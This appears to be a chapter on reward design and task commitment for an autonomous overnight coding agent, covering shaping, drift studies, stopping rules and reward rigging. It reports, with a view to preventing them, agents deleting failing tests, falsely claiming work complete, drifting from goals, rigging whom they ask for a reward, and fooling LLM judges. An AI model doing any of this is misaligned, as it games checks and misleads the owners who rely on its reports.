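The candidate rewards include one that rewards the agent for each gain in fitness as it occurs, so the best candidate can never do worse than that one. It can do much better if the agent has limitations. In one experiment, a simulated bird searched for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only from the same square. When the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another corridor. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

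The bird learned a model of the grid and planned with it, but the model ignored everything except the current observation. It could not represent the fact that the bird had just emptied a corridor. The researchers considered rewards of the form

r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is 0 for an action it took one step ago and 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago. The table shows averages over 200 environments.

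| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (neglected actions) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moved at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck because its model predicted worms wherever it had found them before. Random movement at least took it elsewhere. The bonus for neglected actions made it search the corridors systematically, and it ate far more worms even though most of its reward did not come from eating.

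The bonus helped because it made up for the bird's poor model. A bird that remembered which corridors it had just visited might not have needed the bonus. So the best internal reward depends on the agent as well as the objective. A designer who gives the overnight agent a better memory should check whether its old bonuses still help.

Singh and colleagues also found that the best reward function can encourage a behaviour long before that behaviour becomes useful. In another environment, food appeared in boxes only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function they found gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 when none was, so the agent had a reason to practise opening boxes while they were still empty and was ready to eat when food appeared. They conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly they lead to fitness.

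The researchers' brute-force search tested 54,000 reward functions for the boxes alone, and few owners could rerun a software project that many times. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) replaced the exhaustive search with gradients. A neural network took the agent's whole history as input and produced the reward, which the agent used to update its policy. The researchers calculated how a small change in the network would have altered those updates and hence the extrinsic reward earned over the agent's lifetime. They then adjusted the network to increase that total.

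The agent started each lifetime with a random policy, so only the reward function carried knowledge from one lifetime to the next. In one grid world, the agent had 200 episodes to find an invisible goal and keep returning to it. The goal stayed in the same place throughout a lifetime but moved between lifetimes, so a useful reward had to encourage the agent to search until it found the goal and then stop. Zheng and colleagues report that learned rewards encouraged this kind of long-term exploration. The rewards also remained useful when the environment's dynamics changed or a different kind of agent used them. Policies transferred less well, which they explain by noting that a policy describes how to achieve something, while a reward describes only what to achieve.

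Both methods still need somebody to supply the outside measure. If the overnight agent's fitness were the number of jobs it completed, the search would select the internal reward that led to the most completed jobs, and the agent would probably become even more efficient at reformatting files.

### Bonuses that cancel out

A designer may want to add a bonus that guides the agent without changing which behaviour is best. Most bonuses don't have this property. For example, suppose the overnight agent's score is the owner's value per hour plus k times learning progress. Test repairs overtake documentation when

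0.825 + 0.15k > 2.05 + 0.02k

which happens once k exceeds about 9.4. Beyond that point, the bonus determines the agent's first choice.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer first assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be a rough estimate of how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

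F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Over T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. All paths from the same start lose the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

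Suppose γ is 0.9 and the starting state has a potential of 3. One path passes through a state with a potential of 5 before ending, so its first bonus is 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5 and its second is −5, or −4.5 after discounting. Another path passes through a state with a potential of 1, so its bonuses are −2.1 and, after discounting, −0.9. The first path looks better after one step, which may help the agent learn sooner, but the bonuses total −3 on both paths.

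The cancellation also stops the agent from earning a bonus by repeatedly doing and undoing the same work. If the agent earned 1 for every section it added to a guide and lost nothing for deleting one, it could add and delete the same section all night. With the number of sections as the potential and no discounting, it would earn 1 for adding the section and lose 1 for deleting it. The designer still has to reset the potential of the final state to 0. Otherwise, the agent would keep a bonus for every section it had written, and that bonus could change its choice of task.

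Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that this form is necessary for the guarantee. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. A novelty bonus lacks the guarantee because it is always positive, so the bonuses collected around a loop cannot add up to zero.

The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. As Singh and colleagues point out, further learning eventually replaces those starting estimates. The bird in the corridors needed a lasting bonus because its model never improved enough to do without one. Designers can therefore either use shaping, which protects the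 objective but at most speeds up learning, or search for a reward that compensates for a permanent weakness but may lead the agent away from the objective in environments the search did not include.

### Subtasks that keep the original reward

An agent that sets its own tasks needs a reason to finish them, such as a bonus for reaching a particular state. If that bonus is the only reward, the agent may do damage on the way there. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping the main reward during the subtask and adding a bonus only when the agent stops.

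They describe each state by a list of features x₁, x₂ and so on, and estimate its value on the main task as a weighted sum:

v(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

Each chosen feature i gives rise to a subtask. The agent learns an option, a reusable way of acting with its own stopping rule, that maximises the main reward along the way plus a stopping value:

z(s) = v(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) xᵢ(s)

Here wᵢ is the feature's current weight, and w̄ᵢ is one of the highest values this weight takes over time. The second term is the stopping bonus, which makes the agent prepare for times when the feature will be worth more than it is now. Without the bonus, the subtask would be almost the same as the main task, and solving it would probably teach the agent nothing new.

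For the overnight agent, one feature might be 1 when every test passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose its weight is usually 2 but rises to 8 in the week before a release. The stopping bonus is then 6, so the agent has a reason to learn in advance how to get every test to pass. The quickest way would be to delete the failing tests, and a subtask that rewarded only the feature would permit this. A reward-respecting subtask also counts the owner's main reward, so if that includes a penalty of 20 for deleting a test, the penalty outweighs the bonus. If the main reward has no such penalty, a reward-respecting subtask doesn't prevent the deletion either.

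Sutton and colleagues first tested the idea in a grid with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal in the second room but lost 1 for each step through an area on the direct route to the doorway. An option that took the shortest path to the doorway crossed this area, while the reward-respecting option went around it. The researchers gave a planning program models of the options and the basic moves, then measured how quickly its estimate for the starting square improved. Compared with planning with basic moves alone, adding the reward-respecting option made planning much faster, while adding the shortest-path option made it slower.

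A larger test used four rooms, and moves went in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. It compared options from four sources, with each set added to the basic moves.

| Source of the options | What the options pursue | Speed of planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-respecting subtasks | A doorway, counting the main reward on the way | Fastest |
| Shortest paths | A doorway, in as few steps as possible | Second |
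| Eigenoptions | Directions computed from the layout of the rooms | Third |
| Option-critic | The main reward, with no separate subtasks | Slowest |

Planning with basic moves alone improved more slowly at first than planning with eigenoptions, but eventually reached a slightly higher estimated value than any of the four. Sutton and colleagues caution that this may not be a real advantage, because they compared estimated values rather than what the agent would actually earn. Options therefore helped the planner find a good plan sooner, but did not necessarily improve the final plan.

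The last row shows that using the main reward is not enough. The option-critic method trained its options on that reward alone, but it learned them well only in places the agent often visited. Elsewhere, some of them looked like random behaviour.

A reward-respecting subtask is safe only if its bonus is small compared with the harm it might encourage. With a bonus weight of 1, the option in the two-room grid avoided the penalized area, but with a weight of 100 it took the shortest path straight through. A bonus weight of 100 for passing tests would likewise give the overnight agent a stopping bonus of 98 and make deleting a test worthwhile despite the penalty of 20.

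### The OaK proposal

In these experiments, the researchers chose the features. Richard Sutton's proposed OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge", would have the agent create them as well. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes a cycle of five steps:

1. Construct a new feature of the world.
2. Pose a subtask of attaining that feature.
3. Learn an option that solves the subtask.
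4. Learn a model of what the option does.
5. Plan with the model.

Every part of the agent would keep learning while it was in use, and each learned weight would have its own adjustable learning rate. New features could combine old ones, so the agent's subtasks could become more abstract over time. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton compared this to a baby moving from toy to toy, finding out what it can do with each. The agent would set itself an open-ended series of problems, but still to pursue a reward that somebody else had supplied.

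The 2022 experiments covered the last four steps of the cycle, one after another, in small grids. Sutton and colleagues left for later work how to run the steps at the same time and how to let the results of planning influence which features the agent constructs and keeps. By the 2026 lecture, continual learning was still the main obstacle. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports him saying that conventional deep learning can fail catastrophically at it, either by forgetting old skills or by losing the ability to learn new ones. He thinks solutions are beginning to take shape, but said he could not show large-scale examples mainly because there is no reliable solution yet. Generating new features from existing ones is also unsolved.

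MIT CSAIL, which hosted the lecture, published an abstract that lists the same five steps and presents OaK as a route to superintelligence. The evidence so far supports a much more modest claim, that subtasks which count the main reward can speed up planning in a grid when people have chosen good features. It remains open whether an agent can find good features by itself, over years of use and in something as complicated as a software project.

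### Can one number express every objective?

Shaping and reward-respecting subtasks protect a main reward, so they help only as far as that reward captures what the owner of the overnight agent wants. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. If it is true, some reward function captures whatever the owner wants, but if it is false, some wishes can't be captured by any reward function, however carefully the designer writes it.

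Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They start from preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that produce one history or another. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

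- **Completeness.** For any two options, the owner prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** The preferences contain no cycles.
- **Independence.** If the owner prefers A to B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. It can shrink the difference but never reverse it.

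When all five hold, the utility u of a history that starts with step t and continues as h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This is the return from reinforcement learning, except that the discount may vary from step to step. The first four axioms, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous in economics, guarantee a utility for each history. With only these four, the reward for a step could depend on everything that happened before it, and the fifth axiom removes that dependence.

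Real wishes can easily break these axioms. An owner violates continuity if they would refuse any chance of losing the source code, however small, in return for releasing the program a week earlier. An owner violates completeness if they cannot rank clear documentation against reliable tests and are not indifferent between them.

#### Wishes that depend on earlier steps

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already shown the limits of this kind of reward, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. They considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each type, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a Markov reward for a given task or determine that none exists.

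One of their counterexamples has two states, and the agent must take a different action in each, though it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. The overnight agent would face a similar problem if its owner wanted one language model to write each page and another to review it, in either order. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for writing with model 1 or model 2, and let b₁ and b₂ be the rewards for reviewing with each. The acceptable combinations earn a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁, while the unacceptable ones earn a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂. Both pairs add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, so the acceptable combinations cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

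The wish violates the fifth axiom because the first step reverses the preference about the second. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel and others solved the problem by adding information to the state. If the agent's memory records which model wrote the page, the reward for the review can depend on that record. Agents with memory can therefore have objectives that a reward based only on the current observation could not express, as long as the reward can also depend on the memory.

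In another counterexample, two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude preferences between such policies because both lead to identical histories. This seems reasonable for judging a night's work, but an owner might also care what the agent would do in situations that didn't arise. As long as nobody asks, an agent that would delete the backups if asked behaves the same as one that would refuse. A reward based only on what happens cannot distinguish them, so the owner would need to test the agent in situations where they differ.

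#### Limits on average risk

Bowling and colleagues also show that an objective with a constraint on an average can violate independence and continuity. Suppose the owner wants as much value as possible while keeping the chance of breaking the program below 10%. Plan A is worth 5 and has a 5% chance of breaking it, while Plan B is worth 10 and has a 15% chance. The owner prefers A because B exceeds the limit.

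Now the agent tosses a coin each night and does nothing if it lands heads. A is then worth 2.5 on average with a 2.5% risk, and B is worth 5 with a 7.5% risk. Both risks are within the limit, so the owner should prefer B. The coin reverses the owner's preference even though it affects both plans equally.

A fixed penalty cannot reproduce this reversal. With a penalty of λ for breaking the program, A scores 5 − 0.05λ and B scores 10 − 0.15λ. Plan A scores higher only if λ is above 50, and the coin toss halves both scores without changing their order. Hamidi and Deacon use the same result to argue that scalar reward cannot represent many biological goals. An animal has to keep its temperature and other variables within certain limits to survive, and they regard such needs as constraints to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise.

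The example can also count against the constraint. Once the coin lands tails, the agent will carry out a plan with a 15% risk, which the owner had ruled out. An owner who dislikes this result probably wanted to limit the risk of every plan the agent carries out, rather than the average risk across coin tosses. A violated axiom may therefore show both that a single reward cannot express the owner's wish and that the wish needs restating.

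Some researchers prefer to give the agent several rewards, such as one each for safety, speed and energy use. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof by Miura that several rewards can express more than a single reward can, but add that the extra objectives always violate at least one axiom. An agent with eight hours must also choose how to spend them, so the designer still has to supply a rule for resolving conflicts between the rewards.

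In practice, the theorem seems most useful for finding out what is wrong with a particular objective. It doesn't show that anyone can write down the right reward, even when one exists. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark that it is hard to put "a meaningful dollar figure" on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The overnight agent's table has the same problem, since its owner had to decide that a page of documentation was worth exactly five times as much as a reformatted file.

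### Can an agent choose its final objective?

The owner can't avoid the difficulty of writing an objective by letting the agent choose one, because the agent would already need an objective to choose well. The same regress stops the agent from choosing every criterion behind its decisions.

An agent can still choose what to pursue from day to day. If the bird in the corridors could have compared rewards by how many worms each led to, it would have had a good reason to replace the reward for eating with one that mostly favoured neglected actions. Similarly, the overnight agent might choose tasks by learning progress for 100 hours because the practice would later benefit its owner. In both cases, an existing objective justifies the new one and still ranks above it.

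An agent guided by that objective would normally refuse to replace it. Suppose the overnight agent judges everything by value to its owner and considers switching permanently to pursuing learning progress. Using the figures in the first table, the switch would reduce the value of a night's work from 16.4 to 6.6, so the agent has a reason to decline.

An agent could also acquire a final objective without choosing it. Hamidi and Deacon argue that something like this happens in evolution, which only eliminates organisms that fail to survive and reproduce. It has no fixed target to maximise, yet it has produced animals with many goals. They point to similar search programs, which keep any candidate that passes a minimum test and favour variety among the survivors. In their view, such a process can generate objectives that were not part of the original problem.

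A developer could try this with agents by creating many copies with different objectives and keeping those that passed some test. The surviving objectives would be new, and nobody would have written them, but the agents would not have chosen them either, because the test would determine which ones survived. If copies survived by being useful to their owners, the process might favour helpful objectives, but it could equally favour copies good at appearing useful or avoiding deletion.

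The agent has more room to choose when its objective is incomplete. An owner who says only "help the project" rules out predicting noise but doesn't say how to weigh tests against documentation. The agent could set those weights by looking for further reasons in its memory, such as complaints from users. If those reasons did not decide the matter, it would have to pick arbitrarily. It would then have settled part of its final objective, but only a part where it had no reason to prefer one answer to another.

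## Committing to a task, switching and stopping

After starting its top-ranked task, an agent must still decide how long to stay with it. If it ranks everything again after each step, small changes in its estimates can make it switch repeatedly between tasks. Suppose the overnight agent reconsiders every half hour, alternates between documentation and test repairs, and spends the first 15 minutes of each spell rereading its files. In an eight-hour night it does four hours of work, two on each task. It finishes one page of documentation, worth 4.1 to the owner on average, and repairs no tests. Writing documentation all night would have been worth 16.4.

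An agent that never reconsiders wastes time too. If the owner removes the program's login page at one o'clock, such an agent may spend another three hours repairing the login test. It could have spent those hours on documentation, which is worth 2.05 per hour to the owner, so the owner loses about 6.2.

### Intentions that settle a question

The philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as elements of partial plans. In his account, someone who intends to do something treats the question of whether to do it as settled, and doesn't reopen it without a relevant new reason. They think instead about how to do it, and set aside options that would interfere. The plan can leave details open. For example, a person can intend to visit a city next week and choose the train later. Bratman says people form such intentions in advance because deliberation takes time and because they need to coordinate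 with one another and with their own later actions.

An agent that merely ranks tasks will drop test repairs as soon as documentation scores slightly higher, but one that intends to repair the tests will carry on unless something happens that bears on the decision.

Computer scientists turned this account into the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs describe the world, its desires are outcomes it could pursue, and its intentions are the ones it has committed to. A typical agent repeats four steps:

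1. Update its beliefs from what it observes.
2. Decide whether to reconsider its intentions and, if so, deliberate and choose again.
3. Make or repair a plan for the current intention.
4. Carry out the next action, then check whether the intention has been achieved or has become impossible.

A language-model agent can approximate commitment to a task by keeping a line in its memory that states the current task, the reason for it and the conditions for dropping it.

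### Bold and cautious agents

The second step needs a rule for when to reconsider. *Introducing the Tileworld* presented a simulated robot and an unpredictable simulated world, both adjustable, so that researchers could test whether the best rule depends on the environment. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version in which the agent scores by reaching holes in a grid before they disappear. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity.

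Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because their plans usually remained good and they spent little time deliberating. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because they noticed sooner that a hole was gone or a better one had appeared. The results also depended on how much the agent could observe and how reliably its actions worked.

A software project changes slowly at night unless colleagues in another time zone are working on it, so the overnight agent should usually be bold, rarely stopping to reconsider its task. Ideally, it would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its intention. It cannot know this in advance, but it can watch for events that make a change likely, such as a denied permission, a new message from the owner or a time limit running out.

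Language-model agents show a similar pattern when they revise their plans. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, had Llama-3.3-70B play Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and search a graph that it could see only in part. They prompted it to write a new plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals or never, with 100 runs in each environment. An intermediate frequency worked best in both. They propose that an agent should replan only when

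E[V(new plan) − V(current plan)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

where V is the expected future reward. The costs on the right are the text generated, the time taken and the instability that frequent replanning causes, such as backtracking or oscillating between subgoals. Paglieri and colleagues then trained a smaller model with a reward that subtracted the token cost of each plan. It learned to make a plan, follow it and replan when necessary, and it reached complex achievements more consistently than a model trained without plans.

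### A rule for stopping

Suppose the overnight agent has already begun a test repair, perhaps because it was choosing by learning progress. Let V be the value of the finished repair, p the current probability of success, h the hours still needed, and ρ the value per hour of the best alternative. With T hours left in the night, the agent can expect

- pV + (T − h)ρ if it finishes the repair and then switches;
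- Tρ if it switches now.

The first is larger when

pV / h > ρ

so the agent should compare the value per remaining hour with the alternative's rate. The table uses V = 6 and documentation's rate of 2.05.

| Hours still needed | Value per remaining hour at p = 0.55 | Success probability needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | Over 1, so never |
| 3 | 1.10 | Over 1, so never |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.68 |
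| 1 | 3.30 | 0.34 |

The repair was a poor choice at the start, but with one hour left it is worth finishing unless its probability of success has fallen below about 0.34. The formula omits the hours already spent, which matter only because they have reduced the remaining work and provided evidence about p. Continuing merely because of past effort would be the sunk cost fallacy, but it would also be a mistake to abandon a nearly finished repair because it was a poor choice four hours ago.

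The alternative's rate depends on what the agent still has time to finish. If only one hour of the night remains and half a page of documentation is worth nothing, the best alternative is reformatting files, at 0.98 per hour. The agent should then continue the repair if its success probability is above 0.16. Leaving a task can also take time. If the agent needs 15 minutes to undo its half-finished edits, the threshold in the table's last row falls from 0.34 to 0.26. This delay gives the agent a reason to ignore small differences between tasks, which reduces thrashing (switching so often that it finishes nothing).

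The rule depends on an accurate estimate of the remaining time, h. An agent that always expects to need one more hour can continue indefinitely with a success probability of 0.55. The designer can prevent this by estimating h from records of similar repairs and setting a maximum total time.

Researchers can also measure how strongly a model tends to persist. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measured this with an indifference point, the value of abandoning a goal at which the model is equally likely to abandon it or persist. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had biases similar to people's, while other models' biases ranged from one extreme to the other. For the overnight agent with one hour of repairs left, the indifference point should be 3.3 per hour. If the agent kept repairing tests when documentation was worth 5 per hour, it would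 be too persistent.

### Deciding whether to think again

Applying the stopping rule takes time that the agent could spend working. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated computation as an action with its own expected value:

value of thinking = expected value of the best choice afterwards − value of the best choice now − cost of the time

More thought is worthwhile only if it might change what the agent does, and if the expected improvement exceeds the cost.

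Suppose the agent has one hour of repairs left and can first run a diagnostic check. In its records, 80% of repairs that later succeeded passed this check, as did 30% of repairs that later failed. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability of success from 0.55 to 0.77, so the agent should continue, while a failed check lowers it to 0.26, so the agent should switch.

Without the check, the agent would continue and expect 3.30. With it, the agent expects

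0.575 × 4.59 + 0.425 × 2.05 = 3.51

where 0.575 is the probability of a pass and 4.59 is the value of continuing after one. The check is therefore worth 0.21, which is what the agent would earn in about six minutes of writing documentation. It should run a two-minute check but skip a twenty-minute one. If even a failed check left the success probability above 0.34, the result could not change the decision and the check would be worth nothing.

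### Drift from a task

An agent may also leave its task without deciding to. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market. The system prompt set a goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 trading quarters, the model received news and emails that pressed it to pursue the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget spent on suitable stocks, compared with a run without this pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

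With a prompt that simply stated the goal, scores for four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Telling the model to ignore everything else reduced drift significantly. In another test, the models pursued profit temporarily and then had to return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned reliably even after 64 steps, with only slight drift in the hardest conditions. Models were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks than to buy new ones, so a reviewer who checked only new actions would have missed much of the drift.

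Arike and colleagues suspected that models were copying the pattern of their earlier actions. When they replaced the temporary phase with a long message repeating one token, drift mostly fell. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with meaningless text, drift grew with the number of such replies. They consider this only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

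Newer models resist the pressure better but can inherit another model's drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-step test with a strongly worded prompt and found almost no drift in any model except GPT-4o mini. When the other models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. An owner who upgrades the overnight agent's model but keeps its old log may therefore pass on the old model's drift. Handing over a short statement of the current task and its reason would be safer than handing over the full log, though the paper did not test this.

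Without pressure to change goals, current coding agents stay on task for much longer. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build browser games from detailed specifications, in runs that typically lasted hours and took about a thousand model calls. They sampled operations from each quarter of a run and had a language model judge whether each operation still served the task. Over full runs, the share that did was 96.1% for Kimi K3, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. In most of its lapses, Kimi K3 broke rules about how to work, such as by writing code when told only to plan. These agents had specifications of at least 2,500 words to return to, while a self-chosen task may be only one line long.

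An agent can leave its plan without drifting from its task. On the largest games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations that followed its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter, but nearly all the unplanned work served the task, typically because someone had approved a change. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that the field still has no standard criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation. Nobody approves changes to a task the overnight agent chose for itself, so it should record its reason and its estimates before it switches. A reviewer can then apply the stopping rule to what the agent knew at the time.

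Some instructions may also be harder for agents to keep following than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents violated some constraints in their system prompts much more readily than others, and identified the model's own values, outside pressure and accumulated context as likely factors.

### Persisting with a dead task

A task is no longer worth pursuing once the agent can't complete it or its result no longer matters. Menon and colleagues tested the second case by changing the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions after 15 steps, without sending a message about the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. An owner who edits the overnight agent's instructions should therefore also send it a message about the change.

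In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stop when a task is impossible. They ran several models on solvable tasks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and people who checked a sample judged over 94% of it to be impossible. The researchers told nine models to assess each task first and stop if a necessary tool was missing. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. An agent that isn't told to look for missing tools might do worse than these models.

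An AI system that is good at finishing tasks may not be good at stopping. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks and found that accuracy was on average 21 percentage points higher when the right response was to act than when it was to abstain. Activity is also a poor sign of progress. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, successful builds used 20% to 30% fewer tool calls than builds that stalled.

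### Claiming to have finished

The stopping rule also fails if the agent wrongly records a task as complete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files that fitted within their context windows. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. By this lenient standard, 67.9% of 1,140 reviews were incomplete. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

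*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of simulated databases. In airline and retail customer service, agents claimed success at the end of 45% to 48% of failed runs. In telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the result, the figure was 3%, but one such setting is not enough to establish that the checking caused the difference. In AppWorld, agents that falsely claimed success typically made calls that only read data, then reported that the task was complete.

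Asking another language model to read the log is an unreliable safeguard. Advani tested five models as judges of the customer-service runs, using several prompts. Given a false success and a real one, a judge rated the false one as more suspicious at most 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. A simple statistical classifier trained on labelled runs reached about 83% on new tasks, but when it flagged one run in ten, half of those flags were false alarms. A direct check is better for the overnight agent, such as requiring a repaired test to pass 50 runs out of 50.

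### Signs of failure during a night

These invented entries show how each problem might appear in the overnight agent's log.

| Failure | Log entries | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Thrashing | 01:00 starts installation guide; 01:30 opens login test; 02:00 returns to guide; 02:30 returns to test | Many starts, few finished tasks and no new facts before the switches |
| Drift | 01:00 starts repairing login test; 02:00 reformats the test file; 03:00 reformats the whole folder | Later actions do not help meet the task's finishing condition |
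| Persistence on a dead task | 01:00 owner removes login page; 01:10 to 04:00 agent edits login test 31 times, always expecting "one more hour" | The estimate of remaining time never falls, or the reason for the task has gone |
| False completion | 02:00 reads three test files; 02:05 reports "all tests repaired" | No edit or test run comes before the report |

Frequent switching is not thrashing if the agent learns a relevant new fact before each switch. Likewise, 31 edits to a test may be reasonable if each one rules out a possible cause and the owner still needs the test. A reviewer can't tell from the actions alone whether the agent had a reason to switch or continue, so the agent also needs to record its estimates of success and remaining time.

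## Limiting which tasks the agent may choose

An agent can rank its tasks carefully, finish them on time and report them honestly, and still take up work that its owner would have forbidden. Some hazards come from the freedom to choose any task, because the agent might choose to change what counts as success or to expand what it can do.

### Steering the process that sets the reward

An owner who can't write down a good reward may let the agent learn one from answers and feedback while it works. The agent's actions then affect what it will be rewarded for. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, then adopts the answer as its reward function. Becoming a banker earns 10 and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that its mother will answer "banker"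 and its father "doctor", it should ask its mother to get the higher reward. Since it already knows both answers, it learns nothing by asking and is only choosing its own reward.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent cannot change the expected reward function by acting differently. In symbols, the sum

Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

must be the same for every policy π. Here h is a possible history, P(h | π) is its probability under that policy, and e(h) is the average of the reward functions the agent might have learned by the end of h, weighted by their probabilities. The table applies the condition to three versions of the example.

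| What the child believes | Expected reward if it asks its mother | Expected reward if it asks its father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable |
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable and uninfluenceable |

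A process is uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control fix the reward function and the agent can only discover them. The last row meets this condition, but the second does not, because the parents may disagree, and then the child's choice of parent decides its career.

An agent can exploit a process that is unriggable but still influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess, with its side decided by a coin toss. It normally earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it may reverse the rewards, so that it is rewarded for a Black victory when it plays White, and vice versa. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent should reverse the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

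Suppose the overnight agent takes its instructions from whichever person it messages first. The owner would ask it to repair tests, and a colleague would ask it to reformat files. Each repaired test or reformatted file earns one point. In eight hours the agent can expect to repair 1.1 tests or reformat 7.8 files, so to maximize its points it should message the colleague. This is true even if the colleague takes an hour to reply, because the agent can still expect to reformat 6.9 files in the remaining time. But an agent that waits an hour gets less done under either instruction than one that starts immediately. Armstrong and colleagues show that riggable processes can lead to such choices, which are worse according to every reward function the agent is learning about.

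The paper also presents a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. The owner of the overnight agent can partly achieve this by deciding before the night begins whose answer counts. A reviewer can check the log for questions the agent could already answer, or for signs that it regularly asked the most lenient person.

### Earning the reward without doing the work

An agent can also leave its reward function alone and change what it observes. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau call any mechanism that allows this a "delusion box". With the box, the agent writes a program, d, and receives d(o) instead of the world's output, o.

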